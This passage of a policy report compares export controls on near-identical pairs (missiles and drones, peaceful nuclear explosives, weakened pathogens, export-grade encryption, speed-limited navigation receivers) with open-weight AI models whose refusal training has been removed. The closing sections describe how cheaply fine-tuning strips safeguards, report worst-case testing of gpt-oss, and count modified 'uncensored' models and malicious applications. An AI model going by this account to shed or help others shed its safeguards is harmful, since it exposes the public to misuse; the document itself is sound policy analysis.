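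Ford argued that this was consistent with the Guidelines because they create a presumption of denial, and a presumption that nothing could overcome would be a ban. He was right that members could always approve individual sales, but the Guidelines reserve such approvals for "rare occasions", which is hard to reconcile with a standing exception for a whole class of aircraft.

Ford's practical argument was stronger. He said that refusing to sell slow drones left the market to the suppliers least worried about proliferation. He also observed that even the wisest standards can become outdated if they depend on fixed technical parameters, although his own remedy was another fixed parameter. A threshold for AI models based on a benchmark score or training compute would have the same weakness, and would probably become outdated faster than one for aircraft.

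Critics expected other suppliers to follow the American example. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington research group, said the decision "allows others to ignore international restraints" (Kimball, 2020, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*). She also doubted it would win many sales, since buyers increasingly wanted drones too small for Category I.

Sales figures support her second point. In its *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, counted 69 sales of armed drones by China, Turkey and the United States between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey made 65 per cent of them, China 26 per cent and the United States 8 per cent, and American exports remained rare after the 2020 change. CNAS blames American adherence to the MTCR for the rise of these competitors. That can only be part of the explanation, because Turkey is also a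 member and its best-selling drone, the Bayraktar TB2, carries far less than 500 kg.

In February 2018, Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned that a concession on drones could legitimise a later one on conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles, because armies were increasingly using those too. Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) records his warning.

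### January 2025: launchers and missiles for partners

Seven years later, on 3 January 2025, President Biden signed a memorandum on missile exports that largely made the concession he had feared, though again only for US exports. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the memorandum took effect immediately and that the government had not released the full text.

In its published summary, *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025), the White House promised more flexible case-by-case review of exports of certain Category I missiles, drones and space launchers to partners with strong export controls. The stated aims were to strengthen allies' defences, support American manufacturers and deter adversaries.

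The memorandum also treated space launchers differently from missiles. The United States kept its general policy of not supporting Category I military missiles in countries outside the MTCR. But it would now consider exporting launch technology to "select and vetted" space programmes, including those of non-members, which its 1993 policy had ruled out.

Van Diepen objected in *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy* that this change undermined the principle that space rockets and missiles are interchangeable. He called that principle a "bedrock" of Western opposition to launch programmes in Iran and North Korea. He expected other suppliers to claim the same discretion and send missile technology to their friends, calling it space technology.

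Pranay Vaddi and Ola Craft, who had both served on the National Security Council, defended the change in CSIS's *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies*. They say that American practice had been stricter than that of other members, that companies no longer thought licences were worth applying for, and that South Korea had turned to Russia for launch technology as a result. They also argue that an ally with good conventional missiles has less reason to want nuclear weapons, whereas officials in the 1980s took a missile programme as a sign of nuclear ambitions.

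On interchangeability, Vaddi and Craft reply that countries such as Japan, India and Australia already have launch capabilities and missiles and work closely with the United States. That is a reason to trust those countries, but it does not answer Van Diepen's objection, because Russia or China could say the same about their own partners.

Without the full text, outsiders cannot tell whether the United States might now help a partner with part of a production line. The summary excludes "complete production facilities" that could make a Category I system independently. Van Diepen takes this as reaffirming the regime's absolute ban, but the Guidelines bar all Category I production facilities, including those for subsystems.

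### September 2025: drones treated as aircraft

On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews those of manned fighter aircraft. The MTCR does not cover manned aircraft, so this went further than the 2020 change. The regime's founders had grouped drones with missiles, although drones also resemble manned aircraft.

According to *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025), officials explained the change by saying that they wanted to take business from Turkey and China and that armies everywhere now used drones. Reuters reported that the change would open the way to selling Saudi Arabia more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers. Each sale still needs an individual review under general U.S. arms transfer policy.

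Some American rules still use the old threshold. In January 2026 the Commerce Department made it easier to export long-range cargo and crop-spraying drones to certain allies (Federal Register, 2026). The easier terms exclude any drone able to carry 500 kg for 300 km, according to the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's summary, *BIS Updates Export Controls for Certain UAVs*.

More changes may follow. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) suggests that further reforms "may be appropriate" to help close allies contribute more. A space transportation policy of 20 August 2026 gave the State and Commerce Departments 120 days, until 18 December, to update their controls on launch technology. Sean Wilson, a former White House space official, complains in CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch* that the looser policies of three administrations are barely reflected in the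 detailed regulations that space companies follow.

It is hard to say whether American exceptions have led other suppliers to make their own. China was selling armed drones widely before 2020, and Iran and North Korea needed no American precedent to export weapons. The critics are more convincing when they argue that a government that sells launch technology to its own partners will find it harder to persuade others that it is too dangerous to sell.

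### South Korea's limits

In 1979 South Korea accepted limits on its ballistic missiles under a separate agreement with the United States, and the United States made short-range missile technology available to it. The two governments revised the terms four times before abolishing them after more than four decades.

| From | Maximum range | Maximum payload | Solid fuel in space launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
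| 1979 | 180 km | 500 kg | Restricted |
| 2001 | 300 km | 500 kg | Restricted |
| 2012 | 800 km | 500 kg | Restricted |
| 2017 | 800 km | No limit | Restricted |
| 2020 | 800 km | No limit | Unrestricted |
| May 2021 | No limit | No limit | Unrestricted |

The restriction on solid fuel was meant to separate space launchers from missiles by one technical feature. Large solid-fuel motors suit mobile missiles, so South Korea could pursue a space programme with liquid fuel and learn less about building long-range missiles. Inspectors could also check which fuel a rocket used.

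In 2020 the two governments lifted the restriction for space launchers but kept the limits on military rockets. The same motor could power either, so the rule now depended on what the motor was for. South Korea could develop large solid motors, and only its promise prevented it from using them in a long-range missile. This arrangement and all the other limits ended in May 2021.

The 2001 range limit also had a gap, since it covered ballistic missiles but not cruise missiles, and South Korea developed a cruise missile with a range of 1,500 km. It tested an 800 km ballistic missile in 2017, five years after the two governments raised the limit to that distance, so the agreement may well have held back its ballistic missiles. Karako regards each relaxation as a practical necessity given North Korea's growing arsenal. The United States had the leverage to keep the limits but came to want a better-armed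 ally.

### Evidence that the regime worked

The best-supported benefit of the MTCR is delay. In a paper for the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, which Congress set up in the 1990s, Richard Cupitt concluded that export controls had delayed many technologies, blocked them or made them more expensive. He drew on discussions with officials in the missile programmes of China, India, Ukraine and Russia. One Chinese official told him that "our lab does not get the US technology we want." These officials were well placed to know, though they also had reason to blame foreigners for their setbacks.

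Leonard Spector, writing for the Arms Control Association in 2018, makes the broadest case for the regime. Besides Condor II and the programmes in Brazil and South Africa, he credits diplomacy based on the MTCR's standards with Taiwan's decision to drop a launcher in 1990. He also cites the scrapping of Category I missiles in Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia, and Libya's promise in 2003 to give up its own. Spector acknowledges that outside events, including the collapse of the Soviet Union, changes of leadership and the 1991 Gulf War, helped in nearly every case. In his view, the regime gave diplomats an agreed standard to press for when such opportunities came.

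The regime may also have deterred some governments from starting missile programmes. Spector notes that the great majority of states have neither Category I missiles nor weapons of mass destruction, but many of them probably never wanted either, so their number is weak evidence of deterrence. Karako, who wants to abandon much of the regime, agrees that it raised costs, slowed programmes and helped to shame or deter governments that wanted missiles.

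### Suppliers outside the regime and the spread of skills

The regime failed most clearly with governments that badly wanted missiles and could build them or find a willing supplier. Spector counts five countries that expanded their ballistic missile forces while outside the MTCR: Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and, before it joined in 2016, India. In 1992, 1994, 1998 and 2000, China promised to halt missile exports, but Chinese firms kept supplying missile-related technology to Iran, Libya, North Korea, Pakistan and Syria. American officials tended to attribute this to weak enforcement rather than to deliberate policy in Beijing.

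Some of the regime's original targets have since become suppliers. Iran and North Korea have provided drones and missiles to Russia, an MTCR member. The Guidelines do not stop a member from buying, because they restrain only what members sell.

Alberque and Wright count three states with cruise missiles in 1987, and 23 states and one armed group by 2021. But the number of states with ballistic missiles fell between 2002 and 2022. Neither trend shows what the MTCR achieved, because nobody knows how many states would have had either weapon without it.

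Alberque and Wright also stress that many more countries can now make solid propellants, small jet engines, precision guidance and re-entry materials. Export controls work by keeping the cost of building or converting a rocket high, and the spread of these skills lowers that cost. Montiel (2025), in *Intangible Threats*, adds that knowledge needs to cross a border only once, since the recipient can keep it, use it and pass it on. Montiel gives the example of Jonathan Yet Wing Soong, who transferred specialised aeronautics software to a Beijing university with military ties.

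A harsher report, prepared for the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, found that the MTCR had not achieved its core purpose, according to the Hudson Institute's *Modernizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*. That finding is hard to dispute if the purpose was to prevent missiles from spreading at all, but it is compatible with evidence that the regime slowed their spread.

### What statistical studies can show

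No statistical study appears to have isolated the MTCR's effect. Knox (2017) comes closest in *The State Of The Missile Technology Control Regime*, a paper from an undergraduate research programme at the University of Pennsylvania. Knox compiled data on all the ballistic missiles that countries held as of May 2017, compared their spread over time and between regions, and concluded that the regime had slowed it. Such a comparison cannot separate the regime's effect from the effect of the Cold War's end, which came only a few years after the MTCR began.

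In *Who's prone to drone*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) addressed a different question with a more demanding design, following countries from 1994 to 2019 to analyse which ones sought and obtained armed drones. Until 2010, democracies and non-democracies did not differ significantly. From 2011, non-democracies were significantly more likely to pursue and obtain armed drones, which the researchers attribute to China's entry into the market. This is good evidence that a new supplier can undo other suppliers' restraint. It does not measure how much of that restraint came from the MTCR, since exporters also had political and commercial reasons to refuse sales.

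A better study would be hard to do. Few countries have tried to build long-range missiles, so the sample is small. Governments that joined the regime were often already losing interest in missiles, and the countries it targeted were those that wanted them most. A simple comparison could therefore make the regime look either more or less effective than it was.

### Reform or reinforcement

Karako wants to keep the list of controlled items and the rule that members do not undercut one another's refusals. But he would replace the presumption of denial with a presumption of approval for close allies and help them build factories. If the regime cannot accommodate this, he wants the United States to act outside it. A bill in Congress would remove the presumption of denial for NATO members, other major allies and the Five Eyes intelligence partners. Vaddi and Craft are more cautious. They prefer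 to stay within the Guidelines and license more exports case by case.

These proposals would make the buyer's identity matter more than the rocket's capability. They would spare trusted allies a rule written with other countries in mind, but they depend on allies keeping the technology to themselves, which they may not always do. According to Karako's own history, in 1978 Taiwan tested the Ching Feng, a missile allegedly derived from American Lance technology and from designs that Israel had passed on.

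Arms control specialists want to strengthen the regime instead. Alberque and Wright propose a permanent secretariat, more openness and closer links with the Hague Code of Conduct, and they discuss a binding missile treaty as a more ambitious option. The Arms Control Association wants wider membership and faster reporting of refused licences, after congressional auditors found in 2002 that 65 per cent of members were not reporting refusals on time. Montiel would add a third category of controls, covering knowledge, that would require some experts to get a licence before sharing what they know abroad.

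Most of these changes would need the consensus that the drone proposal failed to get in 2018, and relations between Russia and the Western members have since become much worse. Alberque and Wright themselves gave even gradual reform a low chance of success. Loosening the controls is easier because each government can do it alone.

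## 1968 to 2005: nuclear explosives, weakened pathogens and export-grade encryption

Governments have also written rules for pairs of nearly identical nuclear explosives, microbes, encryption programs and navigation receivers. Some of these rules cover both versions, as the MTCR Annex does for rockets, and others cover only the stronger one. Converting the weaker version into the stronger one took anything from a laboratory research project to running a free program.

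### Peaceful nuclear explosions

In the 1960s American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosives to dig canals and harbours and to release natural gas from rock. The American programme, Plowshare, carried out 27 nuclear tests between 1961 and 1973. An explosive for digging a harbour needs the same plutonium or highly enriched uranium as a bomb and could destroy a city just as effectively, so converting it into a weapon would take almost no work.

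The governments that negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 restricted nuclear explosives regardless of their purpose. The text, on the UN disarmament office's page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, applies to "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". Members without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire such devices or seek help in making them, and members with nuclear weapons promise not to transfer them to anybody. A state counts as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had exploded a device before 1 January 1967, so no other state can qualify by testing one later.

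The treaty is more permissive about reactors than about peaceful nuclear explosives. Article IV preserves every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article III requires members without nuclear weapons to accept international inspection of their nuclear material. The difference makes sense because a country with a reactor still has to extract plutonium and build a weapon, which gives inspectors time to notice, while a country with a peaceful nuclear explosive already has a device it can use as a weapon.

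Under Article V, nuclear-weapon states were to compensate other members partly by making the benefits of peaceful explosions available to them cheaply, without charging for research and development. A country could in effect buy an explosion without holding the explosive. No country ever used the provision, and interest in such projects faded as people worried more about fallout and cost.

On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. This did not break the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India has never signed (Africa Portal, 2023). But the plutonium came from a reactor that used American heavy water and that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes only. India maintained that a peaceful explosion was a peaceful purpose. The treaty's wording would have ruled out that argument, but the Canadian terms left room for it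 because they depended on what the buyer meant to do.

Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporters of nuclear technology began meeting to agree on stricter terms of sale. Raja Ramanna, who led the work on the device, said in 1997 that it had been a bomb. India tested several more in May 1998 and openly called them weapons.

The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which covers Latin America, shows how the ban might have looked with a different definition. It defines a nuclear weapon partly by characteristics that suit it to war, and a separate article allows peaceful explosions. The United States argued that any peaceful device would also be a potential weapon, but Brazil and Argentina long relied on the treaty to claim a right to such explosions. They gave up the claim in 1991. Iran later made a similar argument about missiles "designed to be" capable of carrying nuclear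 weapons.

No country without nuclear weapons has tested a nuclear device under a peaceful label while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty's wording probably helped by removing a convenient excuse, but countries also lost interest in peaceful explosions, which made the ban easy to keep. In 1996 China dropped its request for a peaceful exception to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions but has not entered into force.

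### Weakened pathogens

American rules on dangerous microbes cover a whole class by default and then exempt some versions. The government keeps a list of *select agents*, which are microbes and toxins that could pose a severe threat to public health, and regulates who may possess, use or transfer them. Researchers can often work with an *attenuated* strain, one that has lost much of its ability to cause disease.

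*HHS select agents and toxins*, a 2005 Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, normally controls genetically modified select agents. The department may exclude an attenuated strain if it determines that the strain does not pose a severe threat. If anyone then manipulates the strain in a way that restores or enhances its virulence, the rule covers it again.

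Anyone who wants an exclusion for a weakened strain must apply for it and supply the evidence. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* lists what the application should contain, including data on how often the strain regains its virulence spontaneously and how difficult it would be to restore deliberately. The strain remains under full control until officials have considered this evidence and granted the exclusion.

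Smith, Gangadharam and colleagues, in *Review of Requests to Exclude Attenuated Strains of Select Agents*, counted 79 applications for exclusion made to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from 2003 to 2017. A committee of specialists from several federal agencies reviewed them. Officials approved 60 and refused 19, most often because the applicant had not supplied enough data. Universities made 80 per cent of the requests but were only 32 per cent of the registered institutions. By the end of 2017, 20 of the 46 agents and toxins under the health department's rules had at least one excluded version.

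These figures show that officials can run such a system and that scientists want it. Smith and colleagues counted applications and did not look for cases where someone had restored a strain's virulence, so their study doesn't measure how well people comply once a strain is excluded from the controls.

The rule is a close legal precedent for a rule on removed safeguards. A similar AI rule could leave an open-weight model uncontrolled while its refusal training was intact, and control any copy from which someone had removed that training. Control would depend on whether the dangerous property had returned, not on what the person who modified the model intended.

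The technical resemblance is weaker, because attenuation removes some of a microbe's ability to do harm, while refusal training leaves most of a model's dangerous knowledge in place. A model trained without the dangerous material would be a better counterpart to an attenuated strain. If officials applied the select agent criteria to open-weight models, a model whose refusals were easy to remove would presumably fail them, and its developer would not get the exclusion.

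Enforcement would differ too. A laboratory that restores a pathogen's virulence becomes subject to all the select agent rules, including prior approval for certain experiments. Those rules seriously constrain a university with a licence and a reputation to protect. Similar rules would have much less effect on someone who modifies an AI model at home and uploads it anonymously.

### Export-grade encryption

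Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s American officials wanted to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad because it would make foreign communications harder to intercept. Software companies responded by making two versions of the same product. Netscape's web browser, for example, used 128-bit secret keys in its American version and 40-bit keys in its export version.

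Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 2⁸⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁶) times as many 128-bit keys as 40-bit keys. Early in 1997 Ian Goldberg, at the University of California, Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 computers. At the same speed, finding a 128-bit key would take more than 10²³ years.

By comparison, converting the export browser to full-strength encryption took very little effort. Its encryption functions could handle longer keys, but the browser generated and used only short ones. *Fortify for Netscape* (McKay, 1997) offered a free program that modified the export browser to make its encryption as strong as the American version's. Because one programmer had already worked out the change, users only had to download the program and did not need to understand cryptography.

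The export version of Netscape's next browser included strong encryption but enabled it only when the user connected to an approved website. Outside the United States, only certified banks could get approval, and McKay had heard of none that had. His program also removed this restriction, which was an end-use rule written into software and was no harder to undo than the shorter keys.

### Bernstein and the right to publish

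The controls also applied to publishing encryption programs. Anyone could export a printed book of *source code*, the form of a program that people write and read, but exporting the same text on a disk required a licence. So did posting it online, unless the publisher took precautions to keep foreigners from getting it.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written a program called Snuffle partly to show that the export rules were absurd. They covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint that nobody can work backwards from. Bernstein showed that less than four printed pages of code could turn such a function into an encryption system, so this was another near-identical pair that the rules treated differently. Snuffle left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one.

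The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence for the program, a plain-English version of it and his academic paper, though it later dropped the requirement for the paper. He sued in February 1995. A district judge in California ruled in his favour, and two of the three Ninth Circuit judges who heard the appeal, *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), agreed that the licensing rules violated the constitutional protection of free speech.

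The government had defended a capability rule. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, wanted officials to control encryption software "solely on the basis of what it does", regardless of the ideas it expressed. The majority replied that cryptographers use source code to explain their methods to one another, much as mathematicians use equations, and that code does not lose its protection just because a computer can also run it.

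But much of the ruling was about procedure. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might be inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They were supposed to decide within 90 days, but no deadline applied once they referred a case to the president, and applicants could not appeal to a court. A licensing system with clear criteria, deadlines and judicial review might have survived. The judges also expressed no opinion on *object code*, the form that a computer runs directly. People do not normally read a model's weights to learn its developer's ideas, so in that respect weights are more like object code than source code.

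Bernstein's victory lost its force as a precedent in September 1999, when the appeal court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government then changed its rules, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back without a new decision. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict, but in 2003 the district judge held that he no longer had standing to sue. Another appeal court held in April 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the constitution protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

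### The relaxation of 2000 and the weak modes it left behind

The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000 and largely replaced limits based on key length with limits based on the customer. *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), let companies export encryption of any key length to private users almost anywhere, usually after a technical review. Embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea remained off limits. Foreign governments could buy ordinary retail products, but exporters still needed a licence to sell them anything more specialised.

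A company that had already put a weaker product through review could now lengthen the keys by sending a letter certifying that it had changed nothing else. Publishers of free source code only had to tell the agency where they had posted it. Posting it did not count as knowingly exporting it to a forbidden recipient, even though anyone could download it. Netscape was soon offering its 128-bit browser worldwide in 23 languages, according to InternetNews' *Netscape Goes International with Strong-Encryption Browser*.

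The export versions caused security problems long after companies had stopped needing them. When a browser connects to a website's server, they first agree on which encryption to use, and many servers still accepted the old export-grade options. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) described an attack, Logjam, in which someone who controls the connection tricks the browser and server into using a weak 512-bit key exchange, and can then read or alter what they send each other. (Keys for setting up a connection work differently from the secret keys that scramble the data, and have to be much longer.)

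The attack worked against all the leading browsers of the time. Initially, 8.4 per cent of the million most popular web domains were vulnerable, as were 14.8 per cent of the mail servers that used one common form of encryption. The researchers did the necessary calculation for the prime number that servers most often used at this strength, which let them attack 80 per cent of the web servers that still accepted the export option. Virus Bulletin's *Weak keys and prime reuse make Diffie-Hellman implementations vulnerable* (2015) traces these options to the American export limits of the 1990s. It traces the options behind FREAK, a similar flaw that became public earlier that year, to the same limits.

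These percentages measure the share of systems that were open to attack, and nobody knows how many criminals or governments attacked them. Server operators are also partly to blame for leaving obsolete options switched on for 15 years. But the export rule had led companies to build weak encryption into software used everywhere, so American users were exposed too.

### How the exemption for published information came to cover software

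The concession on free source code brought encryption closer to the way the United States already treated most other software. American export rules have long exempted published information, and an older version of the provision, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Published information and software*, covered software too. That version counted information as published once it was generally accessible to the interested public, for instance in a periodical that was free or sold for no more than the cost of reproduction and distribution.

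Publishing software normally freed it from export control, but in the 1990s officials made an exception for encryption. A rule in the Federal Register (1996) kept control even of published *key escrow* software, which officials might have been expected to favour because a third party holds a spare key that the authorities can obtain.

Officials then narrowed the exception in stages. The 2000 rules let people export free source code after notifying the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2002) then let companies export mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits to most countries without a licence, after a 30-day review. In 2011 it removed much published encryption object code from the regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2011) reasoned that people were free to publish such software and anyone could then download it, so ending the controls would "have no effect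 on export control policy".

That reasoning is sound for a program that is already online. But it depends on the assumption that people are allowed to put the program online, and a government that wanted to keep the program from spreading would have to regulate that step.

*Published*, the current provision in the Code of Federal Regulations, dates from 2016 and treats software and technology alike. Some published encryption software is still controlled, mainly source code and programs whose source code does not meet certain conditions.

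The exception for ready-to-run gun-making files dates from 2020. A drawing can still qualify as published if a skilled person would first have to turn it into machine instructions. Officials thus distinguished between information that people learn from and files that machines can run directly, a distinction that also matters for published model weights.

### Speed limits in navigation receivers

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the timing of signals from several satellites. The calculation is much the same in a phone, an airliner and a missile, but the missile moves much faster. The MTCR Annex of July 1994 therefore controlled receivers that could navigate at speeds above 515 m/s and altitudes above 18 km. The present Annex has no altitude threshold, and its speed threshold is 600 m/s for receivers designed or modified for use in the air.

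The 600 m/s limit is low for a ballistic missile. Ignoring air resistance, a rocket that never exceeded it could fly only about 37 km, and one with a 300 km range reaches about 1,700 m/s. A receiver that stops working at 600 m/s would therefore fail during the part of the flight when a missile most needs guidance. Satellites and space launchers also travel far above the limit, so their builders need controlled receivers.

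A manufacturer can comply by programming the receiver to stop reporting its position above the limit. The permitted and controlled versions may have the same chip and antenna and differ only in their firmware, the software built into the device. How hard it is to convert the permitted version depends on how well the manufacturer has protected that software. Competent engineers in a missile programme can get around even a well-protected chip by writing their own receiver program for general-purpose radio equipment.

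This is more lenient than the MTCR's treatment of rockets, which measures range without regard to limits programmed into the guidance computer. A likely reason is that people buy enormous numbers of navigation receivers, and few need one that works at missile speeds. Controlling every receiver that new firmware could make work at those speeds would burden makers of phones and cars for very little benefit. A receiver is also only one part of a missile, and many missiles use inertial guidance alone.

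Under the 1994 wording, a receiver was controlled only if it worked above both the speed and the altitude limits, but some manufacturers programmed theirs to stop when either was exceeded. Those receivers failed on high-altitude balloons, which move slowly but can rise above 30 km. Cruise missiles and most drones fly slower than 600 m/s, so an ordinary receiver can guide them. The Annex separately controls receivers designed or modified for such craft if the craft can carry 500 kg for 300 km, but this does not stop someone from installing a standard receiver.

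### Which rules lasted

| Pair | Versions the rule covers | Conversion cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful nuclear explosive and bomb | Both | Close to zero | The ban remains in force for treaty members, but India tested outside it |
| Attenuated and virulent pathogen | Both, unless officials exclude the attenuated strain | Officials assess it before granting an exclusion | Still in force in August 2026 |
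| Export and domestic encryption | Mainly the stronger version | Running a free program | The United States largely abandoned the distinction in 2000 |
| Speed-limited and unrestricted receiver | Only the unrestricted version | New firmware, or a receiver program written from scratch | Still in force, with the limit revised |

Both rules that start by covering the whole class have lasted. Of the two that mainly target the stronger version, the encryption rule collapsed within about a decade and the receiver rule survives. How easily the weaker version can be converted into the stronger one cannot fully explain the collapse, since engineers can get around the receiver limit too.

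Demand for the restricted version explains more about which limits lasted. By the late 1990s ordinary people needed strong encryption to shop and bank online, and American companies wanted to sell it to them. Hardly anyone outside the space industry needs a satellite navigation receiver that works above 600 m/s, so few people have had a reason to fight that limit or publish ways around it. Peaceful nuclear explosives had almost no customers left by the 1980s. Biologists who need a weakened strain can apply for an exclusion.

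A rule can therefore last for decades without doing much. The receiver limit may be an example, since there is no public evidence that it has delayed a missile programme. The encryption rule did have an effect while it lasted, because it kept strong encryption out of the standard browser that most foreigners used, and most of them never installed a program like McKay's to add it. But a foreign government or criminal group with something to hide could easily have installed one, and American officials most wanted to read the messages of those groups.

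## 2023 to 2026: open-weight models with refusal training removed

One free program could convert Netscape's export browser to full-strength encryption, and the refusal training in open-weight models has proved about as easy to undo. Toh and Jain (2026) recount in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that in 2023 Lermen and colleagues reversed the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200 of computing. Developers have since tried to make their safeguards harder to remove, with limited success.

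### What removal costs

Some researchers train models to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge and to resist later attempts to restore it. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse this training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of these defences last slightly longer, but still only several hundred steps of fine-tuning (small adjustments of the weights) when outside testers attack them. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make removing them onerous.

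The cost is higher for the largest models. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write that running and fine-tuning these models still takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect mainly well-resourced groups to misuse them. Some of these writers work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models and has an interest in that conclusion. The paper also acknowledges that one modified copy can reach many users, although those users still need hardware that can run it.

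People can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data eroded a model's refusals. A hospital that adapted a model to write medical notes could therefore unknowingly publish a version with weaker safeguards. A legal definition of a derivative would cover the hospital's model if it were based on lost refusals, but not if it required intent to remove them.

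Toh and Jain describe researchers who removed even a closed model's protections, using its provider's own fine-tuning service. But a provider can detect such an attempt and close the account. In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues conclude that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. They find little evidence on how well technical defences work against real attackers, and say it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open model to cause harm.

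### More compliant, not more capable

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight models since 2019. The company's tests of these models confirm that removing refusals leaves a model's abilities roughly unchanged. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained a version of the larger model to comply with harmful requests. That version's refusal rate fell almost to zero, and it kept its scores on general tests, such as a set of difficult science questions.

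Removing a model's refusals can look like an increase in its ability. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after further training it outscored the human experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to better use of a web browser. In cybersecurity, the released model had never refused the test tasks, and its scores barely changed after further training.

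The danger of a stripped copy therefore depends mostly on the model it came from. If the original lacks the knowledge to help anyone make a weapon, so does the copy. Someone with specialist data can train new skills into a model, but that takes more work than removing refusals.

Some harms don't require an especially capable model. The *Second Key Update* reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point describes a pilot test of how readily models would help terrorists, in which modified open-weight models had almost no guardrails left. However, a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj found that modified models complied with 74.1 per cent of unsafe requests.

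### Counting the modified models

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most detailed count of modified models. The researchers searched a large model-hosting site for repositories (pages that hold a model's files) published between January 2024 and early March 2026. They then searched a code-sharing site for applications that used or recommended the modified models. They used a language model to sort the results.

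| What 10a Labs counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate repositories on the model-hosting site | 17,727 |
| Original modified models | 3,471 |
| Repackaged copies of modified models | 8,164 |
| Merges with other models | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |
| Applications using or recommending modified models | 1,643 |
| Applications classed as explicitly malicious | 411 (25%) |
| Applications classed as ambiguous | 1,232 (75%) |

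The people who modify models are mostly not the people who repackage them. At least 1,055 accounts published original modified models, and 61 per cent of those accounts published only one. Others then repackaged the models by compressing them to run on ordinary computers, and three accounts produced 52 per cent of these copies.

This suggests that a hosting site could reduce the supply more by acting against a few repackagers than by pursuing a thousand scattered producers, but the evidence that this would work is thin. One of the three accounts disappeared from the site after the researchers collected their data, along with the 936 copies it had posted. 10a Labs says those models survive as copies elsewhere but does not say how many.

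Production rose sharply once software had automated the process, from about 89 original modified models a month before November 2025 to about 338 a month afterwards. But applications had begun to multiply several months earlier, and 10a Labs links their growth to easier installation. It also found that 41 per cent of the models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which makes them small enough to run on many laptops and home graphics cards, and far smaller than the most capable open models.

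Western developers made 57 per cent of the original models and Chinese developers made 38 per cent. The Chinese share of new repositories grew from 1 per cent in early 2024 to 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed close to half. An American rule that bound only American developers would miss much of this supply.

The totals are rough. The language model classified each repository once, and the researchers did not check its answers against human judgements or measure its error rate. They searched only two sites, so they missed private copies and those on other hosts. They also counted repositories rather than distinct models or users, and the same weights can appear in many repositories.

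10a Labs counted 25 per cent of the applications as malicious, meaning that their purpose was hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that specifically exploited the missing safeguards. It classed all the others as ambiguous, so the study had no category for harmless applications. Across the whole sample, 37 per cent were general chatbots, 16 per cent were cybersecurity tools and 16 per cent processed documents. Nine applications were dedicated malware generators. These labels describe what an application appears to be for, and the study did not establish whether anyone had used one to commit a crime.

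### Testing how dangerous an open model could become

A developer that checks only whether its model refuses harmful requests learns little about what will happen after release. In a *worst-case test*, the developer modifies its own model as an attacker might and measures what the modified model can do. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release.

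Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but not enough to build a comparable model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, trained it further in biology and cybersecurity, and compared the result with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

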